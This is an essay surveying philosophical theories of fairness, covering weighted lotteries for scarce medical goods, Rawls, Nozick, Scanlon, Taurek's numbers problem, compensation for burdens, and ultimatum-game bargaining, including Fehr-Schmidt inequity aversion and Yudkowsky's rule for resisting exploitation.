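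The way benefit is measured can be unfair. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, discusses a plan in Oregon to ration medical care by how much good it did. The plan counted a year of life with a disability as less than a year in good health. If a disabled person and an able-bodied person arrived with similar injuries after a car crash, treating the able-bodied person would count as doing more good. Broome thought denying treatment to the disabled person would still be unfair. A weighted lottery based on the same measure would give the disabled person some chance of treatment, but a lower one than the able-bodied person, for the same bad reason.

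Veldhuijzen reports that Dutch universities used weighted lotteries to admit medical students, giving applicants with higher school grades a better chance. A law banned these lotteries in 2017 because of concerns about fairness, and they were due to return in 2023, also for the sake of fairness.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Harsanyi, the economist who disagreed with Rawls about the veil of ignorance, also gave a mathematical argument for utilitarianism in 1955. As Piller describes it, Harsanyi derived the theory from three assumptions:

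1. Each individual ranks risky options by their expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.
2. Social welfare goes up when individuals' expected utilities go up.
3. Society also ranks risky options by their expected utility.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the third assumption. Suppose the kidney would give either Karin or Leo 10 more years, and each year counts as one unit of utility. Society then assigns a value of 10 to giving the kidney to either patient. Under the third assumption, the value of a coin toss is (1/2 × 10) + (1/2 × 10) = 10. The coin toss is therefore no better than giving the kidney straight to Karin or holding a lottery that gives her a 99% chance. Diamond thought this conflicted with people's sense of fairness, since most of us think it is better to give both patients an equal chance.

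In the original case, where Leo would gain only 5 years, an average of 10 and 5 can't be more than 10. So no lottery can be better than giving the kidney to Karin, however unfair that is to Leo.

One can answer Diamond and keep the third assumption by including fairness in the description of the results. "Karin gets the kidney after a fair draw" may be a better result than "Karin gets the kidney because the surgeon picked her". This fits Broome's theory, since he treats fairness as one good among others. If a weighted lottery's fairness is worth *f* years, the lottery scores 8.3 + *f*, and the hospital should hold it only if *f* is more than about 1.7.

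But utilitarians add up what is good for people, and it is not obvious that *f* is good for anyone. Broome holds that unfairness, like the injustice to Temkin's saints, is bad for the people who suffer it. Hooker (2005) rejects this in *Fairness*. He asks us to choose between two lives purely out of self-interest. The first contains slightly more pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge than the second, but also some small unfair treatment. Hooker thinks the first life is clearly better for the person who lives it.

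He may be right about that choice, but it shows only that a small unfairness is less bad for someone than losing those other goods, not that it isn't bad for them at all. Hooker considers the reply that unfairness might be a harm that any other benefit outweighs, and answers that such a harm would hardly matter. But unfairness could instead be an ordinary harm, which only large enough benefits outweigh.

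### A life against a finger

Hooker has a better-known objection to weighted lotteries. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, I need it to save my little finger, and a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger. Broome's formula seems to require a lottery that gives me one chance in a thousand. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to give you the medicine and wrong to take any risk that I get it.

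If I win the lottery, you will die so that I can keep a finger, and it would be hard to tell you that fairness required this. The average loss is too small to explain the force of this example. If saving the life is worth 1,000 fingers, the lottery yields an average of (0.999 × 1,000) + (0.001 × 1) = 999.001, which is about one finger less than giving you the medicine.

Piller agrees with Hooker about the medicine but thinks Broome's theory can accommodate it. A weighted lottery is a fair procedure, but its result can be unfair, and more so when a much weaker claim wins. Suppose two people have worked to finish a task early and one may go home. If their claims call for a 51 to 49 lottery, giving the person with the weaker claim no chance is a serious loss of fairness, while a win for that person would be only slightly unfair. If one person has done nine times as much work, the lottery would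 be 90 to 10. Taking away the other person's 10 percent chance is a smaller loss of fairness, and a win for that person would be very unfair.

Broome's writing supports this reading, since he recommended lotteries when claims are equal or roughly equal. But on this reading, his theory gives less guidance about unequal claims. Karin's claim, for example, is twice as strong as Leo's, so the two aren't roughly equal, but hers isn't overwhelmingly stronger either. Piller accepts that such cases need a further ethical judgment about which loss of fairness is worse, and Broome's theory doesn't supply it.

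### Claims that are almost equal

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, makes an objection that applies even when claims are close. He agrees that a lottery adds something to fairness, but argues that a fairer outcome always takes priority, however small the difference. On his view, if Karin's claim is slightly stronger because she would gain one day more than Leo, it is fairest to give her the kidney. The hospital should draw lots only to break an exact tie.

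Broome finds it implausible that someone who is very slightly less needy should have no chance at all. He also argues that claims are hardly ever exactly equal, so if lotteries only broke ties, almost any difference between claims would outweigh the fairness of giving people chances. Piller finds this convincing but admits that it assumes what is in dispute, because someone who thinks the stronger claim should win won't see any fairness in the lottery.

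A case from the philosopher Frances Kamm offers some support for Broome. You can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé argue that you should toss a coin. If the sore throat broke the tie, one person would lose a fair 50 percent chance of living, and they argue that no number of sore throats could outweigh that. It seems similarly harsh to take away Leo's chance because Karin would live one day longer.

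Lazenby answers that one day may not make a claim stronger at all, if we should measure life in larger units. He admits that this won't help in every case. He also points out that when two people join a queue at almost the same moment, we normally serve the one who came first instead of tossing a coin, so in practice we don't always give a slightly weaker claim a chance.

Veldhuijzen replies that queues usually decide only who goes first, not who gets anything. That is true at a bakery with plenty of bread, but people also queue for the last tickets to a concert and seem to think it fair that the person at the front gets them. A better reply may be that "first come, first served" is a convention people rely on when they decide to arrive early, whereas people don't decide when to get kidney disease.

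Lazenby's other example comes from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who imagined nurses swapping all newborn babies at random. In a rigid caste society, this would give every baby the same chance of growing up in the highest caste. Lazenby thinks the society would still be less fair than one with slightly less inequality and no swapping. Veldhuijzen agrees but points out that birth is already something like a lottery, so swapping the babies adds very little fairness. The example therefore shows that some lotteries are nearly worthless, not that a lottery can never make up for a slightly less fair outcome.

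### Measuring a claim

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raised a more practical difficulty in 2015. Suppose Ann needs a medicine to save her life. If Bryant needs the same medicine to save a finger, his chance in a weighted lottery should be small. If Charles needs it to save an arm, his chance should be larger, but nobody seems able to calculate how much larger. Fairness can't require what is almost impossible, so Kirkpatrick and Eastwood conclude that it doesn't require weighted lotteries.

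Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, replies that the same difficulty arises when we divide money or grain. We need to know how strong people's claims are there too, yet hardly anyone concludes that fairness in those cases has nothing to do with the strength of claims. Besides, Broome's formula requires only the ratios between the strengths of claims. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine, we can give them equal chances without putting a number on either claim.

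Sharadin also distinguishes what a rule requires from the conditions under which we can follow it. According to one theory of rational belief, people should revise their degrees of confidence by a precise mathematical rule. Few people know exactly how confident they are that a team will win the league, but they can still treat the rule as correct and approximate it. Sharadin thinks we can do the same with fairness.

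This is a good defence of Broome's formula as an account of what fairness is, but it is less useful to a hospital that has to set the odds of a lottery. A hospital that gave every kidney to the patient with the strongest claim would only have to rank the patients. Sharadin answers that any theory will need more than a ranking once it deals with divisible goods, but this hospital may have no such goods to distribute.

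Rough numbers may be good enough, though. If the hospital can't tell whether Karin's claim is two or three times as strong as Leo's, her chance should be somewhere between 67 and 75 percent. If one person would lose an arm and another a finger, Piller suggests a wider range for the first person's chance, from about 75 to 98 percent. He proposes choosing a number from the range at random and then holding a lottery with those odds. If every number in the range is equally likely, this is equivalent to a single lottery that gives the first person an 86.5 percent chance. The method still produces precise odds, but it derives them from a judgment that people can make.

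### Equal treatment that satisfies nobody

Hooker also thinks that fairness requires more than proportion. If I owe two people money and burn it, I have treated them equally, but he doubts that I have treated them fairly. On his view, fairness requires satisfying claims proportionately and as fully as possible, so throwing the kidney away would be unfair.

Piller defends Broome with a similar example, in which Piller marks student essays by rolling dice. Every student has the same claim to a proper mark, and he treats them the same way. They can rightly complain that he hasn't read their work, but this complaint isn't comparative. If he then reads one student's essay and gives it a low mark, that student has a comparative complaint, because the others got a chance with the dice. Piller thinks we need a word for what comparative complaints are about, and that "fairness" is a reasonable choice,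 although he accepts that people also use the word more broadly.

Wintein and Heilmann include both complaints in their theory. Suppose Romeo owes Abram 20 coins and Benvolio 60, but has only 40. He could pay them 10 and 30, or pay them 5 and 15 and keep the rest. Under Broome's formula, these payments are equally fair, since Benvolio gets three times as much as Abram either way. Wintein and Heilmann say that 10 and 30 is fairer, because fairness also requires Romeo to repay as much as he can. They give this requirement priority when it conflicts with proportion.

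If fairness means proper treatment relative to others, Broome is right that it can't require anyone to satisfy claims for their own sake. The disagreement is partly about words, and both sides agree that Romeo should pay out all 40 coins and that the hospital should use the kidney. But Broome describes the hospital as giving up some fairness to save a life, while Hooker counts saving the life as part of being fair, because wasting the kidney would be unfair.

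### Whether fairness comes after claims

On Broome's theory, we find out what claims people have and then treat those claims fairly. Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, argues that this leaves out too much. If fairness consists only in satisfying claims proportionally, it can't help us decide what claims people should have, or how to give away things we don't owe to anyone.

In one of Tomlin's examples, a divorced father takes one daughter to the zoo but not her younger sister. He didn't owe either of them the trip, so Broome's formula doesn't seem to apply. But the younger sister can complain that he was unfair to her, while the girl next door, who also stayed at home, cannot.

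Broome could say that both daughters have a claim to their father's attention, which the neighbour's daughter lacks. This explains why the neighbour's daughter can't complain, but it may not explain the younger sister's complaint, because she may already get plenty of attention. She objects that he took her sister and not her, and she would have no complaint if he had taken neither. If she has a claim here, it seems to be a claim to equal treatment, which we can't explain without already using an idea of fairness.

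Tomlin concludes that the relationship between fairness and claims is at least more complicated than Broome allows. Broome's theory can still help the hospital, because both patients need the kidney and have some claim to it before anyone compares them. It is less helpful to the father, who has to know what would be fair before he can work out what he owes his younger daughter.

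## Giving up fairness for a larger good

Even if the father knows what would be fair to his daughters, he may have a good reason not to do it. If the zoo has only one ticket left, he can treat the girls alike only by keeping both at home, and he may decide that one happy child is better than none. Governments and hospitals face similar choices with much more at stake. Even an impartial person with nothing to gain must decide how much some people may lose so that others can gain more.

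### Three policies

Suppose a government has to choose between three policies that affect three equally large groups, none of which has done anything to deserve more than the others. The first three columns give each group's level of welfare.

| Policy | Farmers | Miners | Clerks | Total | Lowest | Sum of square roots | Sum of −1/welfare² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 9.49 | −0.0300 |
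| B | 9 | 20 | 31 | 60 | 9 | 13.04 | −0.0159 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 20 | 46 | 12 | 11.68 | −0.0145 |

Someone who wants strict equality will choose A, and someone who wants the greatest total will choose B. Someone who follows Rawls's difference principle will choose C, because the worst-off group does best under that policy.

A is hard to defend, because every group does better under C. If the farmers ask why they should give up 2 units, the only answer is that this keeps the miners and clerks from having more than the farmers. *Fairness and Philosophy* argues that only efficient arrangements can withstand questions about how fairly they distribute benefits and the taxes that pay for them, so A would not withstand those questions.

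The harder choice is between B and C. Under B, the farmers have 3 units less than under C, the miners have 6 more and the clerks have 11 more. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, can choose either. If they add up the square roots of people's welfare, B wins. If they instead add up −1/w², where w is each person's welfare, C wins. Under the square root, a small benefit to someone whose welfare is 9 counts about 1.9 times as much as the same benefit to someone whose welfare is 31. Under the other formula, it counts about 41 times as much. So a government that gives priority to the worse off still has to decide how much priority to give them.

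The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual grounds for unequal economic shares as need, existing rights, special services or sacrifices, compensation for discrimination, and efficiency. All except efficiency can explain why the people with larger shares have a stronger claim to them. Efficiency gives the government a reason to let the clerks have 31, but doesn't show that the clerks have a claim to it.

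### Rawls's two principles

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, argued that people in the original position would choose these two principles:

1. Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can have together.
2. Social and economic inequalities must (a) bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, while leaving enough savings for later generations, and (b) belong to positions that are open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity.

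Rawls gives his principles lexical priority, ranking them like words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Liberty comes first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle, and total welfare comes last. Under this ordering, people may not give up some of their political rights for more income, even if those rights hardly affect what the government does and everyone would become richer.

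Rawls applied the ordering to an argument by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that nineteenth-century inequality had made rapid growth possible because the new rich invested their money instead of spending it. Rawls took no position on whether this was true, but he held that the benefits to later generations could not justify the hardships of the poor. A defender of the system, he thought, would have to show that the poor of that time would have been worse off under any other arrangement.

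Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, argued that great hereditary families governed for the good of the whole country. Rawls ranks opportunity above income, so by his standard Burke would need to show that the people with the fewest opportunities would have had even fewer without a hereditary ruling class. Showing that even the poorest people benefited would not be enough.

Rawls's general rule for such cases was that people should tolerate an injustice only to avoid a worse one. Suppose a river is about to flood a valley, and the government can prevent it only by forcing the men of one village to work on the dam all night while everyone else sleeps. Singling out that village is unjust, but a flood is not an injustice, so the rule, read literally, seems to require the government to let the valley flood. Rawls could reply that the government would be treating people unjustly if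 it let them drown. He also admitted that he had probably stated the rule too strongly.

Rawls meant his principles for a society's basic institutions, and he warned that they don't cover someone who is distributing goods among needy people they know. So the principles may help a government choose between B and C, but not a doctor choosing between two patients. Rawls also wouldn't describe a government that chooses C as giving up fairness for a larger good, because he thought it wasn't unjust for some people to have more if this improved the situation of those with less.

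### Nozick's objection to patterns

The American philosopher Robert Nozick would have refused to choose between the policies on the basis of these numbers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they have. People are entitled to a thing if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, received it through a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, or received it to correct a past injustice. On this view, having a smaller share than others does not in itself entitle anyone to more. If the clerks reached 31 through free exchange, the government may not tax them to help the farmers. But if the farmers have only 9 because the clerks' grandparents stole their land, they are entitled to have that injustice corrected.

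In Nozick's best-known example, a society starts with whatever distribution you think is fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The distribution has changed, though everyone spent only their own money. To preserve the original distribution, the government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

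The fans can't complain about the 25 cents, but other people may have a complaint, because Chamberlain's fortune could give his children advantages over children who never bought a ticket. The example also assumes that people could spend their fair shares without conditions, but one could argue that those shares came with a duty to pay tax on large incomes. And Nozick's theory offers little guidance when nobody is entitled to the good yet, as with the pie in the forest.

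### What each person could reject

Scanlon starts from what we can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his full wording). The people concerned must be informed, under no pressure, and looking for principles that everyone could accept.

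Under Scanlon's test, a person may object to a principle only on the basis of what it would do to a single individual. In the choice between B and C, a farmer can object that he would lose 3 units under B, and a clerk can object that he would lose 11 under C. If only the size of the loss mattered, the clerk's objection would be stronger and the government should choose B, but Scanlon thinks being badly off can strengthen a person's claim. His test therefore supports C only if the farmer is so badly off that his loss of 3 outweighs the clerk's loss of 11.

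In Scanlon's most famous example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match that won't end for an hour, but his injury won't get any worse in that time.

If we add up benefits and there are enough viewers, Jones has to wait. Under Scanlon's test, we compare Jones's hour of agony with the fifteen minutes of football that any one viewer would miss, so we should rescue him immediately. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, joked that some Harvard philosophers might act at once, but doubted that most people share this conviction. Even people who share it accept that workers may suffer worse injuries than Jones's while building television transmitters. Perhaps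 the difference is that each worker agrees in advance to a small risk and is paid for it, whereas Jones is certain to suffer if the rescuers wait.

Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, agrees that Scanlon avoids some unacceptable conclusions, but thinks he does so in the wrong way. On Parfit's view, utilitarians are right to count how many people benefit and wrong to ignore how the benefits are distributed. He supports this with two medical cases in which all the patients are 25:

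- Jack will die at 30 and the others at 70. Doctors can let Jack live to 70 or let each of the others live to 75.
- Everyone will die at 30. Doctors can let Jack live to 70 or let everyone, including Jack, live to 35.

In both cases, Jack could gain 40 years and no one else could gain more than 5. On the simplest version of Scanlon's test, the doctors should give Jack his 40 years however many others there are. Parfit finds this fairly plausible in the first case if there are twenty others, or even somewhat more. In the second case, he thinks it is clearly false if there are a million others, and that even six or seven might be enough to make the shorter extension better.

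We can compare this with the earlier rules by treating the length of a life as its welfare. The table, which is not Parfit's, shows how many other patients it takes to outweigh Jack's 40 years.

| Rule | Others would live to 70 anyway | Everyone would die at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total years | 9 | 8 |
| Sum of square roots | 10 | 6 |
| Sum of −1/years² | 35 | 3 |
| Best result for the worst off | No number | 1 |
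| Scanlon's test, simplest version | No number | No number |

The formulas that give priority to the worse off fit Parfit's judgements best. They protect Jack in the first case, where he would die much younger than the others, but not in the second, where the others are as badly off as he is.

However, if missing part of a match harms each viewer even a little, then with enough viewers those formulas still imply that we should leave Jones on the floor. Scanlon suggests that numbers may count when one burden is not much smaller than another. We could then say that enough people losing five years of life can outweigh one person losing forty, but that no number of viewers missing fifteen minutes of football can outweigh one person's hour of agony. But we can get from the agony to the missed football in small steps. It may be better for one person to suffer Jones's shocks than for a thousand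 people to suffer slightly weaker ones, and better for those thousand to suffer than for a million people to suffer shocks that are slightly weaker again. If each step is right and we can combine them, we eventually have to conclude that it is better for Jones to suffer than for enough viewers to miss part of the match.

### One person or five

In Parfit's cases, the patients differ in how much they could gain. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) considers a choice where everyone would lose the same thing. Six people will die unless they get a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people think we should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin if he had no special concern for any of the six, even if the choice were between David and fifty people.

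Taurek first argues that if the drug belongs to David, David may keep it. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask whom they are worse for, since each of the five would lose only his own life. Taurek then supposes that the drug is his own and that David is his friend. He thinks that if David may save himself, a friend may save him too. But if there were a duty to save the five just because they are five, friendship would be a poor excuse for ignoring it. For example, if the five had already contracted for the drug, Taurek couldn't give it to David just because he liked him. Since Taurek thinks he may give David the drug, he concludes that there is no such duty.

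The weak step in Taurek's argument is from what David may do for himself to what somebody else may do for him. Many of us think a man may refuse to give up his arm to save a stranger's life, but that a bystander who can save either the man's arm or the stranger's life should save the life. Taurek accepts that his argument permits the bystander to save the arm. A public hospital also doesn't own its drugs as David owns his, so it isn't free to favour a friend.

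A proportional lottery is a compromise between tossing a coin and saving the five. As *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (2020) explains, it gives each group a chance of rescue proportional to its size. One could draw one of the six names at random. If one of the five is drawn, the drug can save the other four as well.

| Method | David's chance | Each of the five's chance | Average number saved |
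|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With fifty people on the other side, tossing a coin to give David an equal chance would save 25.5 people on average, which is 24.5 fewer than saving the fifty.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that fairness itself supports saving the larger group. If we can save only one of two people, their claims balance. Suppose we could save a third person along with one of them. If we still decided by tossing a coin, we would be acting as if the third person weren't there, so we wouldn't be giving her life the same weight as the others'. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require us to add together different people's losses.

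Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, replies that the argument for saving the larger group assumes more than equality. Under majority rule, one extra vote can break a tie. It can't when decisions must be unanimous, but everyone still has equal power because anyone can block a decision. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule, and Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule. Both treat people as equals because they ignore who the people are. Muñoz finds Taurek's view almost incredible but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it.

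Kamm also argues that when we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, saving Bob and Cait is better, because it is better than saving only Bob, which is as good as saving only Al. Muñoz answers on Taurek's behalf that it may be a mistake to substitute Bob for Al in this argument. Neither death is worse than the other, but they are losses to different people.

Another reason for saving the five doesn't depend on comparing groups. Suppose the six could choose a policy before they fell ill, when each was equally likely to be the one who would need the whole supply. Saving the five would give each about an 83 percent chance of surviving, compared with about 72 percent under the proportional lottery and 50 percent under the coin toss. All six would therefore want the hospital to save the five. This argument is weaker if David always knew that he would need more of the drug than other people,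 because he would never have had an 83 percent chance under that policy.

### The child in Omelas

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, locked in a filthy basement room. The citizens know that freeing the child, or even speaking kindly to it, would end the city's prosperity that day. Most come to accept this, but a few leave and never return.

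Suppose the citizens' welfare is 90 each and the child's is 1, and that freeing the child would reduce each citizen's welfare to 40 and raise the child's to 20. Total welfare is then higher with the child locked up. The steepest formula above favors freeing the child only if the city is small enough. Under that formula, the child's gain counts as 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975, and each citizen's loss counts as 1/1,600 − 1/8,100, or about 0.0005. Freeing the child is therefore the better choice in a city of 1,000 people, but not in a city of 10,000.

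Rawls, Nozick and Scanlon would all free the child, but for different reasons. Rawls would say that prosperity can't justify taking away the child's liberty, and Nozick would say that the child has a right to leave. Each citizen would lose more than the child would gain, but Scanlon could say that the child still has the strongest objection, because the citizens would remain far better off than the child is now. Scanlon's answer could change if opening the door would put every citizen in a room like the child's. Each citizen would then have as strong an objection as the child, and the number of citizens could count against freeing the child.

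Much of what is wrong in Omelas is cruelty, which would be wrong even without the comparison to the happy citizens. One can isolate the unfairness by imagining that the magic worked just as well if people took turns in the room. In a city of 100,000 people who each live 80 years, each person would spend about seven hours there. If the citizens still kept one child there instead, they could no longer say that the city's happiness required it.

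### Three shapes for a limit

Anyone who accepts some unfairness for a larger good needs a rule about when to stop. One option is lexical priority, under which no gain in welfare can justify any loss of fairness. Its main difficulty is that welfare may never affect a decision. A government can always make trials slightly fairer by spending more on them, so if fair trials have lexical priority, the courts will use up the whole budget before the hospitals get anything. Rawls saw this problem, and said that a higher-ranked principle must set definite requirements that a society can meet, such as "every defendant must have a lawyer" rather than "make trials as fair as possible". He also admitted that a lexical order can't be strictly correct in general, though he thought it might be a useful approximation in some conditions.

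A second option is to weigh fairness against welfare at a fixed rate. A government might count one unit of unfairness as being as bad as losing five units of welfare. It would then refuse to impose a serious unfairness for a small gain, but would accept a trivial one to cure a disease. However, at any fixed rate, enough small gains can outweigh any unfairness, which is why Jones had to wait for the match to finish. Someone also has to choose the rate. Rawls thought a theory that leaves such weights to intuition is only half a conception of justice, because people who weigh the same principles differently have no way to settle their disagreement.

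A threshold avoids some of these problems. It forbids a serious unfairness for ordinary gains, but permits it when enough is at stake. Nozick, who treated rights as strict limits on what anyone may do, left open whether people may violate them to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". Most people probably accept something like a threshold for punishing an innocent person to prevent a disaster. But it is hard to say where the threshold is, and strange that a single life should decide whether the punishment is permitted. If the threshold is 2,000 lives, the police may not frame an innocent man to save 1,999 people, but may do so to save 2,000. We could relax the rule gradually as the stakes rise, but then we would be weighing fairness against the larger good at a changing rate, and would need to justify each rate.

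Thresholds can also limit how much one person may lose, but if the limit applies to each decision separately, the losses can add up to far more than the limit. Suppose a town of 100 households has to choose a site for its rubbish each year. Using the site next to Mira's house saves each of the other 99 households one coin a year because it is the cheapest, but a year of the smell is as bad for Mira as losing 5 coins. The town has a rule that no household may lose more than 10 coins for the benefit of the others. The council applies the rule to each year's decision separately, so it chooses Mira's site every year. After 20 years, she has lost the equivalent of 100 coins.

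Weighing each year separately doesn't help her either, since the others together gain 99 coins each time and she loses 5. Yet the unfairness seems to grow, because it always falls on her. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) asks what Taurek would say about a choice between five people who each suffer a certain amount of pain and one person who suffers five times as much. Taurek refuses to add up different people's losses, but his view allows adding up one person's. Mira's 20 bad years all fall within one life, so her losses come to 100 coins, while no other household has saved more than 20.

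So the town should keep a running total. Rawls similarly thought that citizens of a nearly just society should put up with some unjust laws, but only if the burden is spread more or less evenly between groups over time and isn't too heavy in any one case. This helps explain what is wrong when a permanent minority loses every vote. Keeping the total would be hard, though, because the council would have to decide how far back to count and whether a new bus stop outside Mira's house makes up for some of the smell.

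### What the people who lose out are owed

The council could also pay Mira. If the other households together gave her 5 coins a year, each would pay about a twentieth of a coin and still save nearly a whole one. If the town can easily pay her and doesn't, its savings no longer justify her loss, because it could have kept nearly all of that money without leaving her worse off.

The duty to pay doesn't depend on having acted wrongly. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly, since the ship might have been lost if untied. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

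Even Nozick, who opposed taxing people to achieve a fairer distribution of wealth, thought that some burdens call for compensation. One of his examples was a law that forbids people with epilepsy to drive. Most of them might never have caused an accident, but they lose something important so that others will be safer. Nozick thought the people who gain that safety should compensate them for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping to pay for taxis.

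Some losses can't be repaid. If the hospital saves the five, it can't make up for David's loss. It can tell him truthfully that he had as strong a claim to the drug as anyone else, but that it couldn't satisfy every claim. It can also look after his family and try to stock enough of the drug that the next patient like him doesn't have to die.

People who bear a lasting burden can also demand that it end when the reason for it does. If Keynes was right that growth once depended on the rich having much more than others, that could justify the inequality only while growth depended on it. People who benefit from an inequality have a motive to keep believing it is necessary, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide when to end it.

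Compensation doesn't justify everything, however. Suppose a hundred million viewers would each pay a coin to see the rest of the match. If Jones would gladly suffer the shocks for that much money, the rescuers could offer it to him, and he could accept or refuse. But if they leave him there without asking and pay him afterwards, he can still complain that they had no right to decide for him.

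## Accepting unfairness to oneself

Jones could agree to suffer for the viewers' sake because the loss would be his own. People often have to decide whether to accept unfairness they could refuse. Suppose that in an ultimatum game, Oskar has 10 coins to divide and offers Nora 2. She can accept this unfair division, or refuse it and leave them equal, with nothing each.

### The smallest acceptable share

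The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), modelled people who refuse such offers. They assumed that some people dislike having less than others and also, though no more strongly, dislike having more. When there are two people, each one's satisfaction with a division is

own money − *a* × (amount by which one is behind) − *b* × (amount by which one is ahead)

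Here *a* measures how much a person dislikes being behind, and *b* how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is less than 1, because a person with a *b* of 1 would be willing to throw away a coin just to be less far ahead.

We can use this to find the smallest share that Nora will accept. Call her share of the money *s*, and suppose it is less than half. Oskar gets 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) to her and refusing is worth 0. She therefore accepts if *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) is at least 0, which means that

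*s* ≥ *a* ÷ (1 + 2*a*)

However large *a* is, this never quite reaches a half. Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution of *a* that fits the experiments:

| *a* | Smallest acceptable share | Proportion of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | 10% |

If Oskar is selfish and doesn't know which kind of person Nora is, he should offer her a third. Nine people in ten would accept, so he keeps 2/3 × 0.9 = 60 percent of the money on average. An offer of a quarter would leave him with only 45 percent on average, because four in ten would refuse it.

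The same people may accept almost any offer when refusing would achieve nothing. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, several responders faced one proposer, and one of those who accepted was chosen at random to get the share on offer. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Fehr and Schmidt explain that one person's refusal can't prevent the inequality if anyone else is going to accept.

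The formula leaves out people's intentions. According to *Ultimatum game*, an article on decision theory, responders are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 if they know that the experimenter did not let the proposer offer more. The formula gives the same answer whether or not the proposer could have offered more, because Nora ends up equally far behind in both cases.

It also describes what people accept rather than what they should accept. If Nora's *a* is 0, she gains money each time she accepts, but a proposer who knows this will offer her almost nothing. So she needs to consider how people will treat her if they can predict what she accepts.

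### Yudkowsky's rule

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a rule for accepting unfairness to oneself. He imagined two agents who can read each other's source code and therefore make binding agreements. They play four rounds of a game in which each either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

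Without a deal, both players defect every time and get 8 points each. If both always cooperate, they get 12 each, which Yudkowsky takes to be the fair result. But suppose the other player will cooperate three times and defect once, provided you cooperate every time. You would then get 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9, and the other player would get 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14.

You would gain a point by accepting (9, 14) instead of (8, 8). Yudkowsky thinks you should still refuse, because if others can tell that you would accept this deal, they will never offer you a better one. But refusing everything except (12, 12) would also be a mistake, since the other player may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

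His rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose the deal you think is fair gives the other player 12 points, but the other player thinks (11, 13) is fair. You can agree to (10, 11), because the other player gets less than 12 points and so gains nothing by holding out for more. Both of you still do better than with no deal.

Yudkowsky's figure of (11, 13) is slightly too high for this game. Between (12, 12) and (9, 14), each point you give up gains the other player only 2/3 of a point, so when you get 11, the other player can get at most 12 2/3. The argument works just as well with (11, 12 2/3).

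In practice, you might make a list of deals that starts with the fair one and gets worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The other player makes a similar list, and you look for a deal that both lists allow. Yudkowsky would stop well before the deals became as bad as no deal, because a player whose demands are extreme enough should get nothing.

### Refusing at random

Nora can't apply this rule directly to an offer of 4 coins, because Oskar would keep 6, which is more than his fair share. Yudkowsky later dealt with such cases by having the responder refuse at random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates his solution for 10 coins. If Oskar offers 4, Nora accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so on average he gets slightly less than 5 coins (6 × 5/6). If he offers 3, he would keep 7, so she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/7. He therefore can't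 gain by offering less than half, and she still has a good chance of getting something if he does.

The acceptance rates in the table below come from a study that *Ultimatum game* cites. The last column shows what a proposer would earn on average at those rates.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Yudkowsky's limit on acceptance | People who accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
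| $4 | $6 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

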